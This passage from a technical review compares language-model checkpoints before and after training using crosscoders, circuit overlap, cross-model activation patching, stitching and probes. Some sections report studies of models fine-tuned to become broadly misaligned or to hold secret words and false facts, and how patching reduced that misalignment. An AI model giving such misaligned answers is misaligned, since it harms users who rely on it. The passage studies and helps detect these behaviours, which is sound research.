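Kassem and colleagues compared their crosscoder with these results using the same grading scale. The crosscoder and the average difference scored about equally on false facts and harmful advice, and both got perfect scores on the secret word, but the average difference scored higher on the model with a preference for cats. The comparison is rough because GPT-5 could query the models when it worked from the average differences, while GPT-5.2 judged the crosscoder's results from fixed examples alone.

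Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the readable vectors are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the original model's. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models, but loss on ordinary text fell in two of them, which suggests that the constant signal was harming those two models on ordinary text.

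Adding one ordinary document to the training data for every ten fine-tuning documents substantially weakened the signal, and at equal amounts GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. The added text also made some models less likely to treat the false facts as true, so weaker learning may explain part of the reduction.

The researchers found little or no trace of this kind after broad chat training. They caution that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic stand-ins for ordinary post-training, and that methods tested on them may look better than they are. Averaging can detect only the part of a change that is consistent across texts. If training adds a vector on half the tokens and subtracts it on the other half, the average difference is zero. CKA, by contrast, ignores a constant shift completely.

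### What a count of later-only features measures

A later-only feature is a dictionary entry whose earlier decoder vector is at most a fifth as long as its later one. The number of these features depends heavily on how researchers train the dictionary. For the middle layer of the same two Gemma models, the L1 crosscoder had 3,176 later-only features and the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134. An independent L1 crosscoder with 16,384 features had 265, or 1.6% of its features, compared with 4.3% in the larger L1 crosscoder. The smaller crosscoder was also trained without Gemma's chat template, which may have kept it from learning features that fire on template tokens.

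A crosscoder can find no later-only features even when training has changed the network. The BatchTopK crosscoder found none after medical training, although 13 features passed the stricter test based on ν. In the small network from the first section, changing one output weight reversed an answer but left the hidden activations identical. A crosscoder trained on that hidden layer should learn only shared features.

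A high count of exclusive features doesn't show that training built new mechanisms either. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that now fires on different text. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether exclusive features reflect differences in how the models compute or more superficial differences in their activations.

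## Comparing the components and connections that carry out a task

A feature dictionary describes what a model represents at one layer. To compare how two checkpoints carry out a task, researchers find the circuit for that task in each checkpoint and measure how much the two circuits overlap.

### Finding a circuit

The nodes of a circuit are usually attention heads and MLPs. Each component's output reaches every later component through the residual stream, and each of these connections is an edge. A model with 3 or 4 billion parameters has several hundred heads and roughly 100,000 to 400,000 edges.

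Researchers start with pairs of prompts that differ in one detail, such as "12 + 7 =" and "12 − 7 =", and choose a metric M, often the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. In activation patching, they copy a component's output from one prompt's run into the other's and record the change in M. Ablation is a cruder method that sets the component's output to zero or to its average over many prompts. To test an edge, which is a connection between two components, they change only what the first component contributes to the second's input.

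Testing k components on n prompts takes about nk runs, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) explains. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation that scores every component at once from the gradient of M. If patching would change an activation by δ, the estimated effect is

∇M · δ.

This assumes that M changes along a straight line. Suppose M = a² and patching moves a from 0 to 1. The true effect is 1, but the gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) uses edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points between the two activations. With five points, the gradients are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so the estimate is 1.2.

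Researchers then keep the highest-scoring edges. They check the resulting circuit's faithfulness by disabling all the other edges and measuring how much of the model's performance remains.

### Overlap and rank correlation

Node overlap is the Jaccard overlap of two sets of components, and edge overlap is the same for edges. If two lists of k items share s of them, the overlap is

s / (2k − s),

so two top-ten lists with eight heads in common have an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67.

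Spearman's rank correlation compares the order of all the components and needs no cut-off. However, it gives each of the hundreds of unimportant heads as much weight as each of the few important ones. Neither the rank correlation nor the overlap depends on the size of the scores, so both would be 1 if training halved every score.

### Stable components and shifting connections

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, studied arithmetic tasks that models did badly before fine-tuning. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 100, fine-tuning raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy from 46.9% to about 95%. They kept the top 5% of edges as the circuit at successive checkpoints. They then counted the nodes and edges that had entered or left the circuit since the previous checkpoint, and divided each count by the number of nodes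 or edges in the initial circuit. By this measure, edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning and in two larger models. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly reorganizes the connections between components.

However, this comparison tends to make nodes look more stable than edges, because a node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. If a head has 20 edges in the circuit and training replaces 10 of them, the overlap of its edges is 10/30, or 0.33, while the head itself counts as unchanged. Random errors in the edge scores would therefore also make edges look less stable than nodes. An edge with a score near the cut-off may count as a change several times. As a control, researchers could measure the rate of change when they redraw the prompts but keep the checkpoint fixed.

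The edge changes are somewhat useful for choosing which layers should get higher-rank LoRA adapters. When Wang and colleagues gave the higher rank to the five layers whose edges had changed most, accuracy on addition and subtraction up to 300 was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose five layers at random.

### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, studied what models do when a prompt contradicts something they know. A typical prompt states that Lionel Messi plays basketball, then repeats the sentence without the last word. A model that continues with "basketball" follows the prompt, while one that continues with "soccer" relies on memory. Instruction tuning made three families of models much less likely to follow the false claim. (When a longer passage supported the claim with invented details, both versions followed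 it at least 88% of the time.)

Tuning may have "rewired" the circuit, so that different heads now matter, or "gated" it, so that the same heads matter but with different strengths. Under thresholds set in advance, an overlap above 0.6 counts as high and one below 0.3 as low. High head overlap together with a large change in behavior means gating. Edge overlap only shows whether the connections between those heads also stayed the same.

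| Models | Followed the false claim, base and tuned | Head overlap | Edge overlap, top 50 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.5%, 26.3% | 0.74 | 0.61 | Gated, same connections |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5%, 22.0% | 0.60 | 0.39 | Gated, connections unclear |
| Gemma 3 4B | 87.0%, 36.9% | 0.82 | 0.54 | Gated, connections unclear |

The head overlaps are averages over two top-ten lists, one of heads that favor the prompt (context heads) and one of heads that favor memory. Lists this short allow only a few possible values. Seven shared heads give an overlap of 0.54 and eight give 0.67, so for a single list "high" means at least eight shared heads and "low" means at most four. Qwen had one list at 0.54 and the other at 0.67. Its average counted as high, but one fewer shared head would have put it in the undecided middle. A separate ranking based on gradients gave Qwen an overlap of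 0.82 for the top ten heads but 0.54 for the top 20. The rank correlation over all heads, ignoring the sign of the scores, was between 0.82 and 0.91 in the three families.

Pandere and colleagues then made three changes to the five leading context heads in each of the six models: amplifying them, setting them to their average output, and setting them to zero. They did the same with five memory heads. They correctly predicted whether each of the 36 changes would make the model follow the prompt more or less.

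The paper puts the probability of this happening by chance at about 2⁻³⁶, which assumes 36 independent tests. The tests are not independent, because setting heads to zero is nearly the same test as setting them to their average, and the base and tuned models share most of their heads. Counting only the three families and two kinds of head as independent gives six tests and a probability of 1 in 64. A better reason to trust the result is that ablating random late-layer heads changed the rate by 3 percentage points or less on average, while ablating the leading context heads lowered it by 10 to 83 points.

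The effects were smaller in the tuned models, but those models rarely followed the prompt even before the intervention. The effects in the base and tuned versions are much more similar as a share of each model's starting rate. Replacing the five context heads' outputs with their averages cut the rate by 46% in base Llama and 38% in tuned Llama, by 64% and 55% in Qwen, and by 95% and 92% in Gemma. This similarity is stronger evidence that the heads kept their role than the overlap is.

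### How many edges to count

The verdict on the connections depends on the cut-off. Pandere and colleagues report the edge overlap for five list lengths.

| Models | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

All three families count as high with ten edges and would get the verdict "gated, same connections", but none counts as high with 1,000 edges. The paper describes the values in the last column as low, although all of them are above its limit of 0.3 for that label. No cut-off in the table supports a verdict of new connections. Beyond the top ten edges, only Llama's results at 50 and 100 edges support a verdict of preserved connections.

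Two models can also have low edge overlap over a long list and still share the edges that matter most for a task. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* tested the original Qwen model and its converted version on working out which of two named people received something. At 1,000 edges, their edge overlap was only 0.19, meaning that they shared about 320 edges. That overlap would be low under the limits in *Rewired or Gated?*. However, removing the shared edges cut accuracy to 28.1%, whereas removing the same number of other edges left it at 92.4%.

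### The overlap expected by chance

Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers with 24 heads each, or 672 heads. If two top-ten lists were drawn at random, each head on the first list would have a 10/672 chance of being on the second, so the expected number of shared heads is

10 × 10 / 672 = 0.15.

There is an 86% chance that the lists share no heads, a 13% chance that they share one, and less than a 1% chance that they share more. One shared head gives an overlap of 1/19, or 0.05. The probability of exactly eight shared heads is

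C(10, 8) × C(662, 2) / C(672, 10) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Gemma 3 4B has only 272 heads, but even there the expected number is just 0.37.

The overlaps are clearly not random, but this baseline treats every head as equally likely to matter. Nearly all the shared heads were in the upper half of the network. Drawing both lists from Llama's upper 336 heads would double the expected number to 0.30, still far below eight. A later section discusses stricter baselines.

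### Shared components can do different work

Some components matter for almost any task, so finding them in both checkpoints reveals little about a particular mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used EAP-IG to find circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. Circuits for two tasks in the same model had an average node overlap of 0.56, close to the limit Pandere and colleagues set for gating. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs.

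This objection is weaker against *Rewired or Gated?*, which ranked only attention heads and checked their effect on the behavior. It applies more to comparisons of edges. Wang and colleagues found that addition and multiplication circuits shared 51 of their top 100 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.34. At the same cut-off, the circuits of Qwen's base and tuned versions had an overlap of 0.35 on a single task.

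Splitting the model into smaller units makes circuits more specific to a task but less consistent across prompts. When Li and Subramani used individual MLP neurons, ablating a task's own circuit did 29 points more damage than ablating another task's circuit. However, neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts typically made up only about 4% of a single prompt's circuit. Low neuron overlap between checkpoints could therefore reflect differences in prompts as much as the effects of training.

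A component can also remain important to a task while contributing something different. On a task that asks for a year later than a given one, the Qwen model and its converted version shared about 68 of their 100 most important components, but a measure of how sharply the important components favored particular output tokens fell from 3.1 to 0.09.

### Whether a change in strength explains the behavior

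A modest change in the strength of some heads can reverse a model's answer. Suppose the context heads add 3 to the logit of "basketball" relative to "soccer", and the memory heads subtract 2.5. The total is 0.5, so the model answers "basketball". If tuning weakens the context heads by 20%, the total becomes 2.4 − 2.5 = −0.1 and the model answers "soccer". The answer changes even though the heads, their connections and probably their ranking stay the same.

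Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, scaled the outputs of attention heads that had appeared in a model's circuit during reinforcement learning. Halving these outputs in the original model raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 56 to 63. Its score on the 2024 AIME fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, but that is only a drop from four correct answers to one, out of 30 problems.

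Pandere and colleagues haven't shown that a change in strength caused the shift in behavior they observed. They assigned each head a role with the index

(c − m) / (|c| + |m|),

where c is its pull toward the prompt's answer and m its pull toward the remembered one. Doubling both pulls leaves the index unchanged, so it doesn't measure the head's overall strength. The average index moved by only −0.009, +0.003 and −0.046 in the three families, while the rate of following the prompt fell by 41 to 50 points. Changes in the MLPs, which the head rankings exclude, could explain part of the shift. A direct test would give the base model's heads the strengths they have in the tuned model and check whether its answers change accordingly. A study of entity tracking that moved activations between models, covered in the next section, comes closer to such a test.

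The researchers also gave both versions plain text without a chat template, so the tuned models' circuits may differ in normal use. They only tested models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and short lists of heads probably capture less of the mechanism in larger ones. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) examined how a model's earlier yes-or-no answer influences its next answer. Ten heads carried the whole effect in the smallest models but only 28% to 40% of it in models with 70 to 72 billion parameters.

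### Errors in the scores

Attribution scores can rank components wrongly. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of the simple gradient estimate as

½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms,

where H contains the second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. This curvature comes mostly from the layers after the component. It was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Post-training could therefore change a head's score by altering later layers, even if the head itself computes exactly what it did before. Correcting for the curvature in five steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B.

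The choice of method can matter more than the choice of task. When Li and Subramani applied EAP-IG and another attribution method to the same task in the same model, the two circuits had a node overlap of 0.23. Changing two settings of EAP-IG reduced the overlap with a typical circuit to 0.086 in an instruction-tuned Llama model, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025). The prompts also affect the results. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that simple edge attribution is sensitive to the names of people in the prompts, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that EAP-IG finds significantly different circuits when researchers redraw the prompts from the same source.

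High-scoring edges may also fail to do the task by themselves. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared EAP-IG with ACDC, which tests edges by removing them. In the four larger models, ACDC circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept 2% to 15%.

Random errors usually lower the overlap between two checkpoints, so low edge overlap is weak evidence of new connections. High overlap is less likely to arise by chance, although a method that favors the same components in every model could also produce it.

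### How reinforcement learning changes edge strength

Overlap ignores the size of the scores, which Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) mainly study in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*. They estimated how much removing each edge would change a model's loss on its own answers to mathematics problems. Three of their four pairs of models compare a checkpoint before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO or PPO, an older algorithm, and the fourth compares one before and after DPO.

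The table shows three statistics of the edge scores on MATH, for roughly the first 10% of an average answer. Activation intensity is the average absolute edge score. Entropy measures how widely the scores spread over different sizes, and kurtosis is high when a few edges have extreme scores.

| Starting model | Training | Activation intensity | Entropy | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | GRPO | +19% | 0.172 to 0.247 | 357 to 223 |
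| Mistral 7B | PPO | +14% | 0.141 to 0.209 | 451 to 307 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | GRPO | +24% | 0.111 to 0.196 | 1,270 to 920 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | DPO | −1% | 0.160 to 0.134 | 544 to 483 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning engages more of the network's pathways and uses them in more varied ways. In an exception to this pattern, DeepSeekMath's intensity fell slightly on a set of college mathematics problems at three of the four answer lengths tested.

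Higher intensity doesn't necessarily mean that more pathways are active. The scores are proportional to the gradient of the loss, which depends on how confident the model is. If the probability of the chosen token drops from 0.8 to 0.7, the size of the gradient on that token's logit grows from 0.2 to 0.3, which tends to raise all the edge scores together. Each model was also scored on its own answers, so the text differed between the two models in each pair. Kurtosis doesn't change when all the scores grow by the same factor, so its fall is better evidence that importance spread to more edges. But kurtosis also fell after DPO, so the fall isn't specific to reinforcement learning.

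To test whether the internal changes cause the improvement, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct twice with reinforcement learning, using different sampling temperatures (higher temperatures make the model's answers more random). At a temperature of 0.6, activation intensity rose more midway through training, and accuracy on grade-school problems reached 51.2%. At 1.0, accuracy stalled at around 36.5%. The temperature also changes which answers the model learns from, so it could have affected both accuracy and activation intensity without one causing the other.

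## Moving activations from one checkpoint into another

To test whether one checkpoint can use another's activations, researchers insert an activation from one into the other and measure how the output changes. Two checkpoints may be unable to use each other's activations even if they rely on the same attention heads.

### Patching within one model

The method extends ordinary activation patching, which Du and colleagues used to find where Llama and Mistral models draw on stored facts. They asked each model to label statements "TRUE" or "FALSE". The statements came in pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", which differ only in the subject and have the same number of tokens. Each test takes three runs:

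1. Run the model on the true statement and save its activations.
2. Run it on the false statement and record the output.
3. Run the false statement again, but replace the activation at one layer and token with the one saved from the true statement.

The first run is the donor and the third is the receiver. The score for each run is

M = log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE),

and the recovery is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

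recovery = (M patched − M false) / (M true − M false).

A recovery of 0% means the patch had no effect, and 100% means the model answers as it would for the true statement.

### Patching between two checkpoints

Cross-model patching copies an activation from one checkpoint, the donor, into another, the receiver. A forward patch goes from the earlier checkpoint to the later one, and a backward patch does the reverse.

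| Receiver and statement | Inserted activation | log P(TRUE) | log P(FALSE) | M | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, true | None | −0.12 | −2.32 | 2.2 | |
| Base, false | None | −2.00 | −0.20 | −1.8 | |
| Base, false | Base, true | −0.30 | −1.50 | 1.2 | 75% |
| Post-trained, true | None | −0.02 | −4.02 | 4.0 | |
| Post-trained, false | None | −4.03 | −0.03 | −4.0 | |
| Post-trained, false | Base, true | −0.15 | −2.15 | 2.0 | 75% |
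| Base, false | Post-trained, true | −1.65 | −0.25 | −1.4 | 10% |

The forward patch raises M by 6.0 out of a possible 8.0. The backward patch raises it by only 0.4 out of 4.0, although patching in the base model's own activation at the same place recovers 75%. The base model's later layers use information from that place, but they can't use most of what the post-trained model puts there.

Researchers can also give both checkpoints the same input, so that only their training differs. *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes this design from the usual one, which uses two inputs. It also explains that patching locates where information begins to affect the output, which may be well after the weights that training changed.

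High recovery shows that the donor's activation contains the information needed for the answer and that the receiver's later layers can use it. Like matched features, high recovery doesn't show that the two checkpoints compute the activation in the same way.

### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced cross-model activation patching to explain why training on arithmetic had improved an apparently unrelated skill, keeping track of which object is in which box. The prompts describe objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F") and end with an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B gave the right object 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, each scored 82%.

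The researchers first found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama. Some heads find where the object the question asks about appears in the text. Others, the Position Transmitters, carry that position to the last token, where the Value Fetchers use it to retrieve the object. With all other heads set to their average output, the circuit scored 66% in Llama, 73% in Goat and 72% in FLoat, while random sets of 72 heads scored about 1% or less. Further patching showed that the heads had the same roles in all the models.

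Prakash and colleagues then ran the same prompts through Goat and Llama and copied the outputs of Goat's heads into Llama, one group at a time. Patching the Value Fetchers raised Llama's accuracy to Goat's level, and patching the Position Transmitters produced a substantial part of the gain. Patching from FLoat gave similar results. They concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened an existing circuit without changing how it works.

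The Value Fetcher result is weaker evidence than it seems. These heads add the chosen object almost directly to the final token's activation, so patching them largely copies Goat's answer. The Position Transmitter result is more informative because Llama's own Value Fetchers still had to use the better position information to retrieve the right object. A useful control would be to patch the same number of heads from outside the circuit, as *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) does.

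Another experiment supports the conclusion without moving any activations. Goat's own circuit has 175 heads, and when the researchers left only those heads active in Llama, its accuracy rose from 66% to 77%. This closed about two-thirds of the gap to Goat without changing Llama's weights. Some of the other heads had probably been interfering with the correct answer.

By contrast, a simple overlap score would suggest a new circuit. Goat's circuit includes 54 of Llama's 72 heads, but the Jaccard overlap is only 0.28, which is low by the standard of *Rewired or Gated?*. The score is low partly because Goat's circuit is larger. Even if it included all 72 heads, the overlap would be only 0.41. The study covers one task and one base model, so other skills may change differently.

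### Where facts affect the answer

Du and colleagues repeated the three-run test at every layer and token of the statement to map where patching changes each checkpoint's answer. Across seven sets of statements, the maps for Llama's base and instruction-tuned models correlated at 0.98 or higher. The base and SFT maps correlated about as strongly. Mistral's correlations were at least 0.97, except for one of −0.08. In that case, the SFT model gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% even for false statements, so patching had little left to change.

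Some of this agreement is guaranteed. Tokens before the subject are identical in both statements, and these models attend only to earlier tokens, so patching them has no effect in any checkpoint. Patching the last token after the last layer always reproduces the answer for the true statement. A map from an unrelated model with the same number of layers would show how much correlation to expect from the architecture alone.

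The maps also don't show overall strength, because Du and colleagues scaled each one to its own range and set the lower half of the values to zero. Even after these steps, the largest difference at any place in the Llama maps was 0.2 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlations are good evidence that the same places matter in both checkpoints, but not that each place matters equally in both.

### Why forward patches work more often

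Du and colleagues found that moving activations from the base model into the post-trained model almost always recovered the answer, while moving them in the other direction often failed. They concluded that the base model's representations of facts still work after post-training, but that post-training also develops new ones.

The forward result supports the first half of this conclusion well, because the post-trained model's later layers could still turn the old activations into the right answer. But if post-training had kept the old representation at full strength and only added something the base model ignores, backward patches would have worked too. Their failures imply that the old part became weaker or changed form, or that the new part interferes with the base model's later layers.

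In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) found that forward patches also work when they replace the activations of every token at one layer. This is equivalent to running the earlier checkpoint's layers up to that point and the later checkpoint's layers after it. One of their models was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that had become broadly misaligned after training on bad medical advice. Inserting the original model's activations at layer 20, about 40% of the way through, reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 35.6% to 5.0%, even though the remaining layers were still the fine-tuned ones.

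In tests on other pairs of models, adding random noise of the same size as the difference between the two checkpoints did not cause a reversal. Inserting activations from unrelated text turned nearly all the output into gibberish. The effect therefore depends on the earlier checkpoint's activations for the same prompt.

Sharma and Trivedi point out that the later layers may also have changed without being able to overcome the inserted activations, so such a reversal doesn't prove that training changed only the early layers. For this reason, they also patched in the opposite direction. Some behaviors switched at similar depths in both directions, but others took many more fine-tuned layers to install than to remove. Reversals near the last layer show little, because by then the donor has done almost all of the computation.

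Backward patches can succeed, as they did for entity tracking, but success may depend on whether the base model can already produce the behavior. Loos and Eberle (*KV-Cache Patching*, 2026) tested 12 kinds of narrow fine-tuning by swapping only the stored keys and values, the vectors through which attention uses earlier tokens. The receiving model still did its own computation for each new token. They patched in both directions, which gives four possible results.

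| | Base model's cache removes the behavior from the fine-tuned model | Base model's cache leaves it mostly intact |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned cache produces it in the base model | The cache carries the behavior (answering in German) | Either the cache or the new weights are enough (step-by-step reasoning in Llama) |
| Fine-tuned cache does not produce it | The behavior needs both | The new weights carry the behavior (extracting records as JSON) |

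Habits and general tendencies mostly fell in the top left cell and skills in the bottom right. In one example, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The base model never did on its own, but it gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache. Most of these fine-tunes used LoRA at a single learning rate. With higher rates or full fine-tuning, the models seemed to rely less on the cache.

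### Fitting a map between the models

Direct patching assumes that both checkpoints use the same coordinates, so it can fail even when they perform the same computation. In the small network from the first section, the original and rotated networks both output −17.5 for input B, which means no. The original network's hidden activations for that input are (5, 15). Inserting them into the rotated network, whose output weights are (1.8, −0.1), gives 9 − 1.5 = 7.5, which means yes.

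Model stitching solves this by fitting a map T between the two activation spaces. If h is the donor's activation and g stands for the receiver's remaining layers, the stitched network computes

output = g(T(h)).

The map T from one checkpoint's activations to the other's is usually affine. Direct matching chooses T to make the mapped activation as close as possible to the receiving checkpoint's own activation for the same input. Task-loss matching instead freezes both checkpoints and trains T to make the stitched network give correct answers.

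*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) used direct matching, with a penalty to encourage the maps in the two directions to undo each other. Stitching the early layers of GPT-2 small to the later layers of GPT-2 medium gave a next-token loss of 3.08. On their own, GPT-2 small had a loss of 3.07 and GPT-2 medium 2.77, so the larger model's later layers could use the smaller model's activations but did not improve on its predictions.

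Task-loss matching can make two different networks appear to agree. In the version of the small network with one changed output weight, that weight is −2.5 instead of −1.5. A map that multiplies the second hidden activation by 0.6 cancels the change exactly, because −2.5 × 0.6 = −1.5. The stitched network then gives the original answer for every input, which hides the only difference between the two networks. Without a map, the patched network gives −2.5 for input A, the same as the edited network, which correctly shows that the change is after the hidden layer.

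Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) used image classifiers to demonstrate the problem in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They stitched a model trained only on plain colored images into one trained to recognize gray handwritten digits. After they trained the map to match each color with a digit, the stitched network was 100% accurate on colored images, compared with 99.0% for the digit model on digits. The donor's activations contained no information about shape, but they formed ten clusters, one for each color. Even a simple map can send each cluster to activations that the receiver labels as the desired digit. The stitching also worked with clusters of random noise.

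Stitching can also succeed between layers that do different work. *Model Stitching* (2023) reported high accuracy when connecting late layers of one network to much earlier layers of another. In *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity (2024) compared layers within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. Direct matching always identified the same layer as the most similar, but task-loss matching picked a different one in about 36% of cases for one type of image classifier and 76% for another. The task-loss maps mostly produced activations that a trained detector could distinguish from the receiver's normal ones.

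Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test. They generate images that look like noise but give the donor almost the same activations as real images, fit the map on them, and then test the stitched network on real images. If the receiver relies on a cue that the donor does not use, the generated images will usually lack that cue, and a map fitted to the receiver's responses will work poorly on real images. The test revealed differences between classifiers that ordinary stitching had missed.

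For two checkpoints of the same model, it makes sense to start with no map, then try a rotation fitted by direct matching, and use a general affine map only if both fail, because the success of a more flexible map shows less about the checkpoints.

### What a failed patch can mean

A patch may fail because the receiver has lost the mechanism that used the activation. Researchers can check this by patching the same place with an activation from another of the receiver's own runs. If this works, the later layers still use information from that place, and the original patch failed because of the form of the other checkpoint's activation.

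If a fitted rotation makes the patch work, the coordinate system has changed. Such a change is probably uncommon between successive checkpoints, since a fitted rotation made almost no difference in Zhou's experiments.

The activation may also fall outside the receiver's normal range. Suppose post-training doubles the length of every activation. A backward patch then makes the base model's residual stream twice as long as usual. The later blocks normalize their inputs, so they still add vectors of the usual size, which halves their relative influence. Rescaling the activation before inserting it would test this explanation.

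Broken text is another sign of an activation outside the normal range. In one of Sharma and Trivedi's tests, about half of the responses from a patched Llama-2-7B were empty, repetitive or meaningless, compared with at most 10% for each of the other five models. When Loos and Eberle patched the base model's full cache into models trained to convert sentences into structured commands, 17% to 41% of completions fell into repetitive loops. If researchers count broken text as the absence of a behavior, they may conclude that a patch removed a mechanism when it only disrupted the model.

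A patch can also fail because it moves the wrong part of the activation. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) patched a fine-tuned model's activations into its base model. Patching only within planes the researchers had chosen in advance raised accuracy from 36.3% to 37.3%, while patching along the few directions in which the two models' activations differed most raised it to 73.0%.

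## Reusing probes and steering vectors on a later checkpoint

Patching moves a whole activation from one checkpoint to another. Researchers can also move a single direction and use it as a probe or a steering vector. A probe reads a property from the later checkpoint's activations, and if it still works, that checkpoint encodes the property in the same way. A steering vector changes the later checkpoint's behavior, and if it still works, that checkpoint's later layers still act on the direction.

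One of these tests can succeed where the other fails. In the small network from the first section, the single-weight edit reversed an answer, but any probe of the hidden layer would still work after it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues that a direction can carry information without affecting later choices, and that reading and steering together make a stricter test than either alone. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) reports that representations become readable before edits along the same direction start to change the answer.

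### The two protocols

The reading test has four steps:

1. Fit a probe at one layer of the earlier checkpoint. For an activation x, its score is w · x + b.
2. Freeze w and b, along with any rescaling of the activations.
3. Apply the frozen probe to the same layer of both checkpoints, using texts that were not in the training data.
4. Fit a second probe on the later checkpoint with the original training texts, and compare the two.

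The usual measure is the AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Step 4 helps explain why a frozen probe does worse on the later checkpoint. Suppose its AUC drops from 0.90 to 0.80. If a new probe trained on the later checkpoint reaches 0.90, the information is still there, but in a different direction. If the new probe also reaches only 0.80, the old direction works as well as a new one, and the property has become harder to read.

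To test whether a steering vector still works, researchers take a direction v from the earlier checkpoint, often the difference between its mean activations on two kinds of text. While the later checkpoint generates an answer, they replace its activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. They compare the change in behavior with the changes caused by the later checkpoint's own vector and by random vectors of the same length. They also add the same vectors to the earlier checkpoint to see whether they already had these effects there.

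### A probe for harmful requests

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran the reading test on four base models. Each base model had two successors: a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by SFT on about 800,000 samples from its R1 pipeline, and an instruction-tuned model from the base model's own developer. (Tsatsos left out models trained only with reinforcement learning because their activations had barely changed.)

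The probe separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Its training set, XSTest, contains 450 prompts and by design has alarming words in both classes, as in the harmless question "How can I kill a Python process?" Tsatsos averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt and tested the probe only on types of prompt absent from its training data.

A model's safety direction runs from its mean activation on safe prompts to its mean activation on unsafe ones. The rotation in the table is the angle between the safety directions of the base model and its successor.

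| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Base probe on base model | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
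| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

Moving the probe to a successor changed its AUC by −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from a separate benchmark, OR-Bench, the change was −0.015 to +0.053. The size of the rotation did not predict the size of the change.

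Comparing the frozen probe's score on the successor only with its score on the base model slightly overstates how well it transferred. The successors separate the two kinds of prompt more clearly than the base models do, and in all eight cases a probe trained on the successor scored higher than the frozen one, by 0.006 to 0.033. The frozen probe still detected the separation present in the base model but missed part of what the successor added.

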